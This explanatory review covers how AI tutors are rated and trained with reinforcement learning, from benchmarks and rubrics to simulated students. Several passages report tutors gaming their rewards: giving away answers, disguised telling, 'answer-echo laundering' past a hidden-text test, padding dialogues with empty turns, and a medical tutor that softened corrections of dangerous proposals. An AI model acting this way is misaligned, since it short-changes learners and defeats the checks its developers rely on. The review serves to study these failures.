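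Still, the 84% success rate comes from a fairly easy comparison, since the expert was rewriting the novice's reply to improve it. Two good versions of a tutor would differ less, so the model would probably tell them apart less reliably.

The benchmark's own results suggest another weakness: the trained judge's preferences appear to depend strongly on the manner of a reply and rather little on whether the tutor understands the problem. The benchmark also tests whether a model can reach the right answer after a student has proposed a wrong one. A small Llama model with 3 billion parameters did so 13% of the time, but the judge preferred its tutoring replies to those of human teachers in 64% of cases. GPT-4o reached the right answer 84% of the time and had a win rate of 50% against the teachers, which rose to 82% when it was told to nudge students and ask guiding questions. LearnLM, Google's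 model for education, combined high scores on both measures better than most, reaching the right answer 74% of the time with a win rate of 64%. It was also the only model whose performance did not drop in longer dialogues.

Macina and colleagues present the benchmark as a way to decide which models are worth studying with real learners, and warn that developers who optimise for its score could make tutoring worse.

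### Whether the move suits the moment

MRBench always marks a tutor down for revealing the answer, and MathTutorBench's judge always favours hints and questions. But a pupil who is completely lost may need an explanation, and one who has just solved three equations may need a harder equation. *When Help is Unhelpful*, by Zhang, Ross and colleagues, introduces TutorMoments, a test built around this difference in what pupils need.

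In one study, 27 experienced mathematics teachers read transcripts of real online tutoring with American pupils in grades 2 to 7. The teachers marked moments when the tutor should have given support (*scaffolding*, such as breaking a problem into steps) or demanded more of the pupil (*pushing for rigor*, such as asking why an answer is right), and explained in their own words what the situation called for. When several teachers commented on the same moment, they all agreed on whether it called for scaffolding in 68% of cases, and on whether it called for pushing for rigor in 63%. These figures are not directly comparable with kappa, but they suggest that experienced teachers often disagree about what a pupil needs next, even when they would agree on whether a message contains a hint.

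Zhang and colleagues selected 520 moments, half where most of the teachers thought the tutor should give support and half where most thought it should push. An AI tutor gets the real transcript up to that point and writes three messages, with a simulated student answering in between. A judge model then describes what the tutor did and classifies it. The tutor succeeds if it does what most of the teachers thought it should, without doing too much of the student's thinking. Each AI tutor took the test twice, once with a plain request to tutor well and once with instructions that explained when to support and when to push.

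| Tutor | Support when needed: plain → instructed | Push when ready: plain → instructed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% → 86% | 21% → 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% → 90% | 22% → 71% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27% → 77% | 5% → 53% |
| Human tutors | 46% | 18% |

With a plain request, every model tested usually failed to challenge pupils who were ready for it. Adding a paragraph of instructions changed this more than switching models did. Newer models have come out since, but the effect of the instructions is probably the more lasting result. The human tutors' scores look poor partly because the teachers were asked to look for missed opportunities, so the moments include many that those tutors handled badly.

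The instructions also describe what the test rewards, so the higher scores partly show that models can follow a description of the marking scheme. Zhang and colleagues checked for this by measuring how much each tutor's mix of moves differed between the two kinds of moment. With the instructions, Claude Opus 4.8's score for pushing quadrupled, but this difference hardly changed (from about 0.17 to 0.18 on a scale where 0 means identical behaviour). A tutor can raise its score a lot by asking pupils to justify their answers at every opportunity, whatever they need. The instructed models asked for justification about three to five times as often as the human tutors.

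The judge, also Claude Opus 4.8, found 90% of the moments where teachers had noted support from human tutors, but only 55% of those where they had noted a push. About a quarter of the pushes it reported were not in the teachers' notes. Nobody has yet checked it this way on AI tutors, and it may favour its own style.

### Counting words and turns

Some measures, such as counts of words and turns, need no judgement about quality. *TeachLM* (Perczel, Chow and Demszky, 2025) compared AI tutors with recorded lessons from Polygence, a company whose human mentors guide students through research projects. Students supplied about 30% of the words in lessons with a human mentor, but only 5–15% with off-the-shelf AI tutors. Human mentors averaged 72 words before letting the student speak, while most models wrote 150–300. Lessons with human mentors lasted about 150 turns, while most models ended theirs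 within 30 to 80.

The models talked to a simulated student that Perczel and colleagues had trained on what real students said in the lessons. In the team's records of real people using a GPT-4 tutor, the users wrote 10.5% of the words. They wrote about as much per turn (26 words) as students said to human mentors (23), so their share was low mainly because the tutor's messages were long.

Student talk time is easy to improve without improving the teaching, because shorter tutor messages, such as "Check that line again", raise it automatically. Perczel and colleagues acknowledge that any model could do well on their measures by following simple rules, and that optimising for these measures alone does not guarantee good teaching. They chose talk time partly because a trial on the Polygence platform had linked it to students' confidence and satisfaction, which are uncertain signs of learning.

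Word counts are still useful for finding faults that are obvious without a trial, such as a tutor writing 300 words at a time to a twelve-year-old.

### How much research stops at ratings

Adak and colleagues audited 88 studies of AI tutors published through August 2026 and sorted each by the strongest claim about learners that its evidence supports.

| Strongest evidence in the study | Studies |
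|---|---|
| A component or single response works as intended | 12 |
| The tutoring is of good pedagogical quality | 49 |
| The tutoring changes what happens next in a task or dialogue | 17 |
| People learn more | 9 |
| People retain the skill later or transfer it to new material | 1 |

Of the studies, 76 (86.4%) assess at least pedagogical quality, 27 (30.7%) show some effect on a later task or interaction, and 10 (11.4%) measure human learning. One study measures transfer or delayed retention.

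Adak and colleagues warn that these percentages are not failure rates. A paper that introduces a judge model or a simulated student need not claim that anyone learned anything, and both MRBench and MathTutorBench are among the 49. Their levels rank the type of claim, not the quality of the work, so a careful rating study can be better research than a sloppy trial. A fairer denominator is the 62 studies that built or tested an explicit teaching strategy, of which ten (16%) measured human learning. Such measurements are therefore scarce even in studies of how to teach, though less so than "one in 88" suggests.

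The audit counts papers, so a large trial has the same weight as a small one. If a study rated a tutor but did not test learning, the audit also cannot show whether the tutor would have passed such a test.

### What ratings are good for

Many studies use ratings, and for good reasons. Ratings are quicker and cheaper than a trial with pupils, and they let researchers compare how several tutors answer the same pupil at exactly the same point of confusion. A trial cannot do this, because each pupil gets one tutor at a time and the tutoring changes the pupil.

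Ratings can catch a tutor's errors before any pupil sees them. Maurya and colleagues cite an earlier study in which ChatGPT, acting as a tutor, gave incorrect feedback 59% of the time. It would be wrong to expose a class to a tutor like that just to measure the harm. Current models are far more accurate, but the same reason for rating them first still applies.

Ratings also help to explain why a tutor failed. A trial may find that pupils learned nothing, but that result alone doesn't show which messages were at fault. MRBench showed that GPT-4 found students' mistakes but then left the students with nothing to do. TutorMoments showed that models explain too much and rarely ask for reasons, problems a developer can try to fix right away.

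How much a good rating proves depends on the criterion. A tutor that gets 3 times −2 wrong has failed under any view of teaching. But whether it should have told Tom the answer or asked him for it depends on which would help him learn more. The rubric sets the preferred choice in advance, based on general principles such as that active students learn more. Experiments support these principles, but mostly for whole lessons and courses. Whether a particular question at a particular moment teaches more than an explanation is usually untested, so a high score on such a criterion shows only that the tutor did what the theory recommends.

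Experts also do not share a single theory of teaching. Google's LearnLM team, as Perczel and colleagues recount, found it "prohibitively difficult" to define ideal behaviour for an AI tutor, and instead trained its model to follow whatever teaching instructions a teacher or developer gives. If Tom is lost, the full solution in the second row of his table might be the best of the three replies, but a rubric that penalises revealed answers would still mark it down. More raters or a more accurate judge model would make that score more precise without removing the penalty. Zhang and colleagues' test comes closest to allowing for what the pupil needs, but they have not yet examined whether pupils learn more from tutors that score well on it. Only the few studies that rate a conversation and then test the same learners check directly whether higher ratings go with more learning.

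## Rewards used to train tutors, and what they pay for

Most of the tutors that researchers rate are general-purpose models given a page or less of instructions. Developers can also train the model itself to score well on some measure, but only 15 of the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues audited did so. Those 15 are worth a close look because training tends to raise a score in the easiest way, which shows what the score measures.

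### How a score changes a tutor

In *reinforcement learning*, the tutor practises on a simulated student, a language model that plays the learner. The tutor holds several dialogues about the same problem, such as Tom's equation, and these differ because language models choose their words partly at random. Suppose four dialogues receive rewards of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, an average of 0.5. The training procedure adjusts the model to make the tutor's messages in the first dialogue more likely and those in the last less likely, while the two dialogues with average rewards have no effect.

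All the tutor's messages in a dialogue share its reward, so a pointless remark in a successful dialogue also becomes slightly more likely, until the effect averages out over other dialogues. Only differences in reward affect training, so if telling Tom the answer and helping him find it get the same reward, training won't favor either.

The procedure needs many dialogues. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which the tutor held roughly 16,000 dialogues on about 2,000 problems, at a cost of around $400. No school could supply that many lessons for an experiment, so a model has to play the learner.

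### Paying for the next correct answer

Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, wanted a tutor that followed a rubric and also helped the student get things right. They started from saved dialogues about arithmetic word problems, in which crowd workers had tutored a student played by GPT-3.5. At each point they collected four possible next messages: the human tutor's, one from GPT-4o and one each from two smaller Llama models. Each message got the score

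s = λy + (1 − λ)r,

where y is the predicted probability that the student's next answer will be right, r is a rubric score from GPT-4o, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and λ sets the balance (0.5 by default). The predictions came from a model trained on similar dialogues. Given one turn that the student got right and one that the student got wrong, it assigns the higher probability to the right one about 76% of the time.

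Two messages became a training pair when their scores differed by more than 0.1. Direct preference optimisation then made a small Llama model more likely to write messages like the better one and less likely to write ones like the worse. This is simpler than the procedure above because it works on single messages and needs no new dialogues.

The predicted chance that the student's next answer would be correct averaged 0.65 after the trained tutor's messages, compared with 0.49 after GPT-4o's and 0.45 after the human tutors'. The trained tutor scored 9.37 out of 10 on the rubric, almost the same as GPT-4o's 9.40.

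One of their examples shows where the gain came from. Chloe buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 per half dozen, and the student has to find her profit on 50 dozen. The student correctly works out that a dozen sells for $60, but counts the whole $60 as profit.

| Tutor | Next message, in short | Predicted chance of a right answer | Rubric score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | It isn't $60 profit, because Chloe had to buy them. Try again. | 0.33 | 4 |
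| GPT-4o | The profit per half dozen is $30 − $25 = $5. Recalculate the total. | 0.59 | 10 |
| Trained tutor | First find the cost of half a dozen. How much is $50 divided by 2? | 0.84 | 10 |

With λ at 0.5, GPT-4o's message scores 0.795 and the trained tutor's scores 0.92, a large enough difference to form a training pair. But the student already had the sales per dozen and only needed to subtract the $50 cost, so halving 50 was an easy but unnecessary step. Only the human's message explains what was wrong with the $60, and it scores lowest of the three on both measures.

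Scarlatos and colleagues acknowledge that the trained tutor raises the predictions mainly by setting easier tasks. They add that most of these tasks, such as working out how long a 200 GB download takes at 2 GB a minute, take more thought than halving 50. Breaking a problem into manageable steps is often good teaching. But the reward is the same whether the student needed the smaller step or could have managed the larger one, and a tutor that always chooses the next step gives the student no practice in choosing it.

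Two university students compared the tutors' messages at 50 points in the dialogues and, on average, also rated the trained tutor's messages most likely to lead to a correct answer. But their rankings hardly agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement) or with the prediction model (0.08). Scarlatos and colleagues attribute this partly to near-ties, and name the lack of real students as their main limitation. Even a perfect prediction would measure how a student performs with help, one message after the tutor gives it.

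### Paying for the solution and charging for handover

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained on whole dialogues. Their tutor, which later papers call TutorRL, started as Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. A slightly larger Llama model played the student. After each dialogue the student wrote eight solutions to the problem, with the conversation still in view. The share of correct solutions is r_sol. Judge models also checked whether the tutor had given away the solution and whether its manner was suitable, for example brief and not domineering. If every check passed, r_ped was 1; otherwise it was 0. The reward was

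r = r_sol + (r_ped − 1)λ.

An accepted dialogue therefore earns r_sol, and a rejected one earns r_sol − λ.

Suppose students reach a correct solution 95% of the time when the tutor tells them the solution, and 55% of the time when it questions them patiently. If the judges always reject telling and always accept questioning, and λ is the penalty for rejection, the reward is 0.95 − λ for telling and 0.55 for questioning. Questioning therefore gets the higher reward when λ is above 0.40.

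Real judges make mistakes. If they reject a share c of the telling dialogues and a share f of the questioning ones, questioning wins on average only when

λ > 0.40 / (c − f).

Khan Academy's judge catches 71% of handovers and wrongly flags 3% of other conversations. With those error rates, λ has to be above 0.59 for questioning to earn more than plain telling. If the tutor finds a disguised way of telling that the judge catches only 20% of the time, the threshold for questioning to earn more than disguised telling rises to 2.35. At λ = 1.5, plain telling would earn about −0.12, questioning about 0.51 and disguised telling 0.65, so training would get rid of plain telling but favour disguised telling over questioning.

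These are the main results on 500 problems that the tutor had not seen in training. The pedagogy score comes from the MathTutorBench scorer, which was not part of the reward.

| Tutor | Rise in student's solve rate (points) | Dialogues with handover | Pedagogy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 11.3 | 29.3% | −0.2 |
| Trained, λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% | −2.8 |
| Trained, λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% | 2.7 |
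| Trained, λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% | 3.9 |
| Trained, λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% | 3.2 |
| Trained, λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% | 3.6 |
| Trained, λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o | 33.1 | 35.2% | 1.5 |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9% | 6.8 |

Without a penalty, the tutor learned to give the solution in nine dialogues out of ten. The student solved about a quarter of the problems before the dialogues and about 60% afterwards. The tutor model itself solved 66% of such problems before this training, so the student's result is close to what it would get by copying the tutor's answers.

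Raising λ reduced handover, but unevenly. Because r_sol lies between 0 and 1, any λ above 1 would give every accepted dialogue a higher reward than every rejected one if the judges made no mistakes. Yet at λ = 1.25, 15.1% of dialogues still contained a handover. Training may not have finished, or the different judge model used for the final count may have caught handovers that the training judges missed.

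Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues read the table as a trade-off between the student's success and good teaching, and suggest that LearnLM may withhold too much when a student needs direct help. They may be right, but the table isn't enough to tell, because neither column measures learning. Every student took the test on the problem just discussed, with the tutor's words still in view. A tutor that spends the dialogue on an idea the student could use elsewhere gets no credit if this problem remains unfinished. The pedagogy score is a rating of messages and has the same limits as other such ratings. LearnLM's student could have learned more than the others, less, or anything in between.

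Both columns can also fail to reveal the same bad dialogue. The paper's example of good guidance, from the tutor trained with λ = 0.75, is about a student who meant to press the x² key on a calculator, pressed √x by mistake and got 9. The number entered was therefore 81, and the correct key would have given 81² = 6,561. The tutor says that the original number must be 9², asks what 9² is, and then says that the right key would have given 81. It adds that it isn't giving the answer away, asks for the answer, and praises the student for having "figured it out on your own". The answer is wrong, and the tutor supplied most of it. The solve rate would probably have exposed the wrong answer, but it can't show how much of the work the student did.

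Training with λ = 1.25 raised the tutor's ratings but not its ability to diagnose mistakes. On one of MathTutorBench's tutoring tasks, the share of cases in which its messages beat human teachers' rose from 37% before training to 57% after. Its score for locating a student's mistake fell slightly, from 0.39 to 0.35. Reinforcement learning did little damage to the model's own mathematics. On a set of school word problems, the untrained model scored 86.8%, a version trained by reinforcement learning scored 86.1%, and a version trained to imitate approved dialogues scored 79.5%.

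Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that a delayed test of transfer would be a proper measure of learning. They also acknowledge that nobody has yet validated their simulated rewards with real students.

### Testing on a new problem with the tutor's words hidden

The most direct attempt to fix this reward is Eduardo, a training method that Macina and colleagues present in *The Assistance Dilemma*. Two of them had also worked on TutorRL. Eduardo changes what the student has to do after the dialogue, in four steps.

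1. Before any tutoring, the simulated student tries a variant of the problem 16 times. The variant has new numbers or a new story but needs the same method.
2. The tutor and student discuss the original problem. The tutor never sees the variant.
3. The training program replaces each of the tutor's messages with the word "(hidden)". The student's own messages stay.
4. The student tries the variant another 16 times, with only this censored conversation to look at.

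One original problem, for instance, is to find the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, which is 53. Its variant uses 34,034, for which the answer is 50, so remembering 53 doesn't help.

Hiding the tutor's words during the test matters because this student has no memory apart from the text it is given. It could consult the tutor's turns if it saw the full dialogue, so hiding them limits it to what it wrote itself.

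If p_before and p_after are the shares of correct attempts, the gain is

gain = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

when the student improves, and simply p_after − p_before when it doesn't. A student that goes from 4 correct attempts out of 16 to 8 has a gain of (0.50 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.33. Going from 8 to 12 gives 0.25/0.50 = 0.50, because the same four extra correct attempts close more of the remaining gap. Falling from 4 to 2 gives −0.125.

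A judge model then applies two *gates*, checking that everything the tutor said was correct and that the tutor did not give away the solution. If either check fails, the reward is −0.2 regardless of the student's gain. If both pass, the reward is the gain, reduced somewhat when a positive gain came with very long messages or long hidden reasoning. A dialogue that teaches a little and gets a reward of 0.10 therefore beats one that gives away the solution and would otherwise have got 0.33, and there is no λ to tune. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had tried a similar fixed penalty for every rejected dialogue, and Eduardo combines that idea with a different test.

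To find out what each part contributes, Macina and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model four times, once with the full method and three times with one part removed.

| Version | Gain on the variant | Dialogues with handover | Messages preferred to a human teacher's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| Without the gates | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| With the tutor's words visible in the test | 0.24 | 13% | 65% |
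| Tested on the original problem | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |

(The 13% is unreliable. In that version 27% of the tutor's messages reached the student empty, and an empty message can't give anything away.)

All four versions gain between 0.23 and 0.25, with widely overlapping margins of error, even though handover ranges up to 61%. The simulated student improves by about the same amount whether it works out the solution or copies it. Testing on a new problem and hiding the tutor's words remove the extra reward for telling but do not penalize it, so without the gates the tutor keeps telling. Macina and colleagues say this and conclude that a reward for learning gains cannot by itself separate teaching from telling.

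The same thing happened with a model of 14 billion parameters. Training cut the share of dialogues in which it handed over the solution from 98% to 32%, but the student's gain rose only from 0.19 to 0.21. Two tutors that hand over the solution in most of their dialogues still produce gains of 0.13 and 0.14. Much of the gain probably comes simply from the student having worked on a similar problem. The formula compares the student's performance before and after tutoring, but doesn't compare it with that of a student who spent the time working alone. During development, the team saw tutors fill dialogues with empty turns and still get rewarded for progress the student made unaided.

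A more sensitive student model might make it possible to distinguish good tutoring from bad. *StudentSim* (2026) reports that a chess tutor trained with a purpose-built student model did better in a human study than one trained with GPT-5.4 playing the student. That result alone does not show how closely such models resemble real learners.

Macina and colleagues also note that the ablation used only one model size, one training run per version, and one saved model from each run. A second run might change some of the differences in the table. The drop in handover with the gates is the result most likely to hold up, because it is large and has an obvious cause. The case for the new-problem test is weaker. Removing it did not change the gain, but it lowered the share of messages preferred to a teacher's from 78% to 56%. That share comes from the MathTutorBench scorer, so the best evidence for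 using this test of learning is a rating of dialogue quality.

### What the Eduardo tutor learned to do

Macina and colleagues then classified the messages of their largest model, with 27 billion parameters, before and after training.

| What the tutor does | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Explains | 18.5% | 3.9% |
| Supplies an answer | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Asks a guiding question | 23.2% | 41.4% |
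| Asks the student to justify something | 9.0% | 21.8% |

The fall in the first two rows is expected, because the gates penalise supplying answers. Requests for justification rose even though the reward does not include them. The reward can still encourage them indirectly, because when a student explains a step, the written reasoning remains after the tutor's words are hidden. The training instructions were also an influence, since they included the fairly strong hint that students remember best what they choose, work out and put into their own words.

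During training, the tutor's requests for independent work fell to zero. A human tutor who thinks a pupil has understood will often set another problem and keep quiet, which helps the pupil work without the tutor later. In this training, each dialogue covers one problem and the test follows at once, so the tutor gets no reward for letting the pupil work alone. A reward meant to encourage unaided skill therefore removed the most obvious way to practise it. Dialogues that cover several problems, with a test after the last, might bring back independent work, but nobody has shown this yet.

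Hiding the tutor's words also builds in the assumption that learning shows up in what the student writes. A real pupil remembers some of what a teacher says, but this reward gives no credit for an explanation that the student understands and doesn't write about. The reward may suit a pupil who can already do most of the work, but a beginner sometimes needs to be shown. The training instructions let the tutor demonstrate an idea on a different example when a student is truly stuck, but even then only the student's written response can count toward the reward.

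A tutor can get around the mask too, by stating the answer and asking the student to repeat it, which leaves the answer in the student's own messages. Macina and colleagues observed this and called it "answer-echo laundering". The correctness gate now also rejects dialogues in which the tutor dictates what the student should write.

Training did not always beat good instructions. On TutorMoments, the trained 27-billion-parameter model scored 0.44 for pushing students who were ready, close to Claude Opus 4.8's 0.48. With instructions that described the scoring, Claude's score rose to 0.92 and the trained model's to 0.67. The judge for these scores was different from the one in the original study.

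### Why the handover rates disagree

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues (2025) found handover in 29% of dialogues with untrained Qwen2.5-7B, and in 5% to 25% after training with a penalty. Macina and colleagues (2026) measured handover at 93% for the same base model and 83% for the trained TutorRL model. Training appears to have largely solved the problem in the 2025 results but to have made little difference in the 2026 results.

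Most of the difference seems to lie in what counts. The earlier judge rejects a tutor that gives the full answer at the start, reveals all the key steps in one message, or walks through the whole solution without involving the student. The later judge rejects a tutor that

- states the final answer, even inside a question, before the student has written it;
- names the key method before the student has attempted anything;
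- lays out the whole path and leaves only arithmetic.

Suppose Tom has just read 3(x − 2) = 12, and his tutor opens with "What do you get if you divide both sides by 3?" The earlier judge would probably accept this, since the question covers a single step and leaves Tom something to do. The later judge must reject it because the tutor has chosen the method before Tom has tried anything.

The two evaluations also used different judge models, tutor instructions and limits on dialogue length, so the definition may not explain the whole gap. But training cannot explain why the untrained model went from 29% to 93%, because both papers used the same model.

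The comparison fits the worry about disguised telling. Training against the earlier judge removed most of what that judge rejects, but under the stricter definition the rate fell only from 93% to 83%. The tutor may have learned to hand over answers through small questions. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues saw this in tutors trained with a low penalty, which offered fragments of the answer such as "2+3=?". Finding out how much of the remaining handover is of this kind would require both judges to score the same dialogues.

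Handover rates from different papers should therefore not go into one ranking.

### A medical tutor that gave spoilers and avoided corrections

Mathematics tutors mostly exploit rewards by giving answers. A tutor for medical students also learned to avoid disagreeing. He, Yang and colleagues (2026) built it in *ClinTutor-R1* to lead a group of students through a patient's case, as a senior doctor does on a ward round. Language models played the patient and the students. The team noticed two shortcuts in early experiments with simple rewards.

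When the reward depended on whether the group reached the right diagnosis, the tutor revealed the diagnosis early, the same behaviour as TutorRL's at λ = 0. When the reward favoured friendliness, the tutor became too agreeable and sometimes softened or skipped a correction after a student proposed something dangerous. A rater who looked only at tone might have preferred that tutor. He et al. do not report how often either behaviour occurred.

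Their final reward adds up scores for the form of the dialogue, the analysis of each student's thinking, and medical accuracy and safety. A serious failure of safety, accuracy or format replaces the total with −15, so a warm manner cannot make up for bad medical advice. To test this veto, they trained a version without it. On one set of cases, the rating for medical professionalism and safety dropped from 8.26 to 6.92 out of 10. The rating for teaching strategy barely moved, from 8.33 to 8.30, so checking only that score would have missed the problem.

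The veto applied to 8–12% of the tutor's attempts early in training and to fewer than 2% later. He and colleagues take this as a sign that the tutor learned the limits. The count comes from the same kind of judge that trained the tutor, so the drop alone could also mean that the tutor learned which violations the judge misses. Three medical education experts gave the tutor 8.57 for professionalism and safety, which makes that explanation less likely. Two hundred medical students also tried the system and rated it highly, but they took no test of what they had learned, and the team says longer trials are still needed to show lasting gains.

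### Limiting what the tutor may choose

Like the gates and the veto, *MC-CPO* (Olukola and Rahimi, 2026) replaces a trade-off with a rule, but it does so for a system that chooses exercises and doesn't hold conversations. The system is rewarded for engagement, which developers often measure by completed tasks, correct answers or time spent. It may offer an exercise only if the student's estimated mastery of everything the exercise builds on is at least 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training also sets limits on how often students make no progress, get too little challenge, or engage without learning.

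Their simplest simulation offers two actions. One gives an engagement reward of 1 and teaches nothing, and the other gives 0.6 and teaches something. Trained on engagement alone, the system picks the action that teaches nothing 99.9% of the time. With the limits, it almost never does. The example is built to produce this result, but it shows why removing that action after training doesn't work. The system never learned to use the other one, so its engagement falls to nearly zero.

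In a larger simulation with 25 concepts, Olukola and Rahimi also tried adding a bonus for mastery to the engagement reward. It made no difference at any of five weights, from 0.05 to 5. They attribute this to mastery changing so little at each step that the bonus is close to zero. This would be a problem for any tutor rewarded at each step.

The evidence from real platforms is weaker than it first appears. Olukola and Rahimi used records from Junyi Academy in Taiwan and a Chinese mathematics platform to set up further simulations, but no live student used their method. The average gain in estimated mastery per simulated episode was 18.3% larger with their method than with the other methods on the Junyi data, and 54.0% larger on the Chinese data. The Chinese results for the system without limits are also identical to those from an earlier, purely artificial course with 15 concepts, including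 an engagement score of 34.64 and a score of 69.92 for exploiting the reward. Two different courses should not give identical figures, so these results need checking before anyone relies on them.

They also counted how often a student in the records answered correctly without a rise in mastery. This happened in 26.5% of the interactions they analysed from Junyi and 3.1% of those from the Chinese platform. They treat each case as engagement with "no real learning gain" and take the cases together as proof that the problem exists in deployed systems.

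An exercise can be useful even if a correct answer doesn't raise the student's mastery level on the platform. If a platform raised the level after every second correct answer, half of all correct answers would count as empty, even if the student learned something from each. A student already at the top level can't rise further, and may be practising to avoid forgetting. Learning can also happen before any measure detects it, as it did in Tolman and Honzik's rats. Some of the 26.5% surely are exercises that taught nothing, but the records don't show how many.

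The two percentages measure different things. Junyi's records contain the platform's own decisions to raise or lower a student's level. The Chinese records don't, so Olukola and Rahimi estimated mastery from the answers themselves, with a running average that moves 8% of the way towards 1 after each correct answer (from 0.50 to 0.54, for example, or from 0.95 to 0.954). Every correct answer therefore raises mastery unless the student is already at the maximum, so a case without a rise is hardly evidence that the student failed to learn. Olukola and Rahimi attribute the gap between the platforms to the students' different success rates, but the two definitions of mastery could produce a gap like this by themselves.

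## Whether simulated students can stand in for real ones

TutorRL and Eduardo learned from thousands of lessons in which a language model played the student. Fourteen of the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues audited use a simulated student to train or evaluate a tutor. Training makes the tutor better at whatever raises the simulated student's score, so it helps real students only if they respond to teaching in a similar way.

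### Ways to build a simulated student

The easiest way to simulate a student is to give a language model a prompt such as "You are Tom, you are twelve, and you find brackets hard." A strong model then acts confused, even though it can solve equations with brackets. Developers often add a personality or a summary of earlier lessons to the prompt.

A weaker model makes real mistakes, so it doesn't have to fake them. TutorRL's simulated student failed most of its problems before tutoring. But these may not be the mistakes a twelve-year-old would make. A small model might misread a long word problem but always multiply the 2 by 3 when expanding 3(x − 2), a step a child might forget.

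Developers can also train a model on what real pupils wrote, but most pupils leave few records. In the collection of English learners' writing that *StudentSim* uses, the median learner wrote three essays. *StudentSim* therefore first trains a model on many learners' records together, then adapts a copy to each learner.

A simulated student can also be tied to an estimate of ability. In the simplest version,

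P(correct) = σ(ability − difficulty),

where σ is the function that MathTutorBench's scorer uses to turn a difference into a probability. A pupil with ability 0.5 gets an exercise of difficulty 1 right 38% of the time, and 62% of the time once ability has risen to 1.5. A program can use this to decide whether the next answer should be right. That controls how often the student fails, but the language model still has to invent the mistake.

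### What "learning" means in a frozen model

During a lesson, the simulated student is normally *frozen*, meaning that the numbers set inside the model by training no longer change. Only the text it reads gets longer. If a simulated student called Tom writes 3x − 6 = 12 after a hint, the model is continuing a transcript that now contains the hint. Tom is back where he started if the developer deletes that transcript, but as long as it is kept, every word remains available to him, even a year later.

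Delaying the test adds nothing when the simulated student is a frozen model, because a model given the same text is as likely to succeed after a month as after a minute. In Roediger and Karpicke's study, the students who reread lost their lead within two days. A frozen model can't lose its lead this way unless its developers add a rule for forgetting, and then the result depends on that rule.

The simulation also leaves out effort. A simulated student doesn't get tired or close the window, so a tutor can ask it twenty questions in a row without it quitting. A prompt can tell the model to be bored, but nothing ensures that it gives up when a real pupil would.

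A strong model has also known algebra all along. After a hint it may simply stop pretending, which looks exactly like fast learning.

### Comparing simulated and real pupils

Adak and colleagues distinguish several kinds of resemblance to real learners, which suggest three tests of a simulator:

- Does it make the errors that real pupils make?
- Does its success rate match that of pupils at the level it is meant to represent?
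- Does it respond to different kinds of help as they do?

For training, the response to help matters most, because training acts only on differences in reward. Here are some invented learning gains:

| | Gain when the tutor tells | Gain when the tutor questions |
|---|---|---|
| Real pupils | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Simulator A | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Simulator B | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Simulator A learns far too fast, but a tutor trained on it would still learn to ask questions. Simulator B has the correct average gain of 0.15 and might perfectly match real pupils' errors and success rate before the lesson, but a tutor trained on it would learn to tell pupils things instead of asking them questions.

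The other two tests still matter. A tutor has nothing to teach a simulated student that can already solve everything, and it can't practise responding to Tom's bracket error if no simulated student makes it.

### Errors and success rates

Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, used about 1,900 online chats between trained tutors and middle-school pupils on Eedi, a mathematics platform. Each time a pupil was due to reply, they gave a model the real conversation so far, had it write the pupil's next message, and compared this with what the pupil actually wrote.

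| Simulated student | Same kind of move | Right or wrong when the pupil was | Same error when the pupil was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, simple prompt | 50% | 59% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5 mini, told how it would be scored | 58% | 59% | 0.9% |
| Small Llama model trained on pupils' messages | 67% | 57% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4.1, given a summary of how this pupil behaved in this same chat | 51% | 68% | 18.7% |

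The simple prompt is nearly the same as the one Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used for TutorRL's student. Prompted models do slightly better than the trained one at matching whether pupils' answers are right or wrong, but only because the models are usually right and most of the pupils' answers were too. The prompted models also write too much. Real pupils averaged about 4 words a message, while one of the prompted versions averaged 11. The trained models wrote too little, and the best of them averaged about 2 words.

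The error scores look very poor, but the test is stricter than training requires. A real pupil might make a different mistake on another day, so nobody knows the highest achievable score. A simulator used for training also doesn't have to predict what one particular pupil will do next. It only has to make the bracket error about as often as a real class does. For training, the more worrying result is that prompted models give correct answers too often. Since every prediction starts from the real conversation, the study also can't show how a simulated pupil would behave over a whole lesson or after a different hint.

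It is also hard to make a model succeed as often as real students do. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students’ Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*, found that strong models outperform the average student at every grade without instructions to perform at a lower level. Telling a model to answer like a student in a given grade changed its results, but no combination of model and prompt matched real students across both subjects and all grades.

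Teachers notice other differences between simulated and real students. Martynova, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Effectively Simulate Human Learners?*, interviewed 12 teachers who had tutored GPT-3.5 in the role of a sixth-grader. Those lessons are part of MathDial, the dataset that supplied most of MRBench and the data for the tutor that was rewarded for the next correct answer. Eight of the teachers said that some of their own students give up or go quiet when stuck, whereas the simulated students always tried again. The simulated students also sometimes agreed too readily with a correction, or went from confusion to understanding in one step. They wrote 68% of the words, compared with 12% to 34% for students in comparable human conversations.

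Yet when teachers rated the MathDial conversations individually, they called 79% of them typical of a sixth-grader. Both judgements can be correct, because each conversation may resemble one with an attentive pupil while the collection lacks pupils who stop trying. Checking transcripts one at a time won't reveal that gap, and a tutor trained on such students won't learn how to respond when a pupil gives up.

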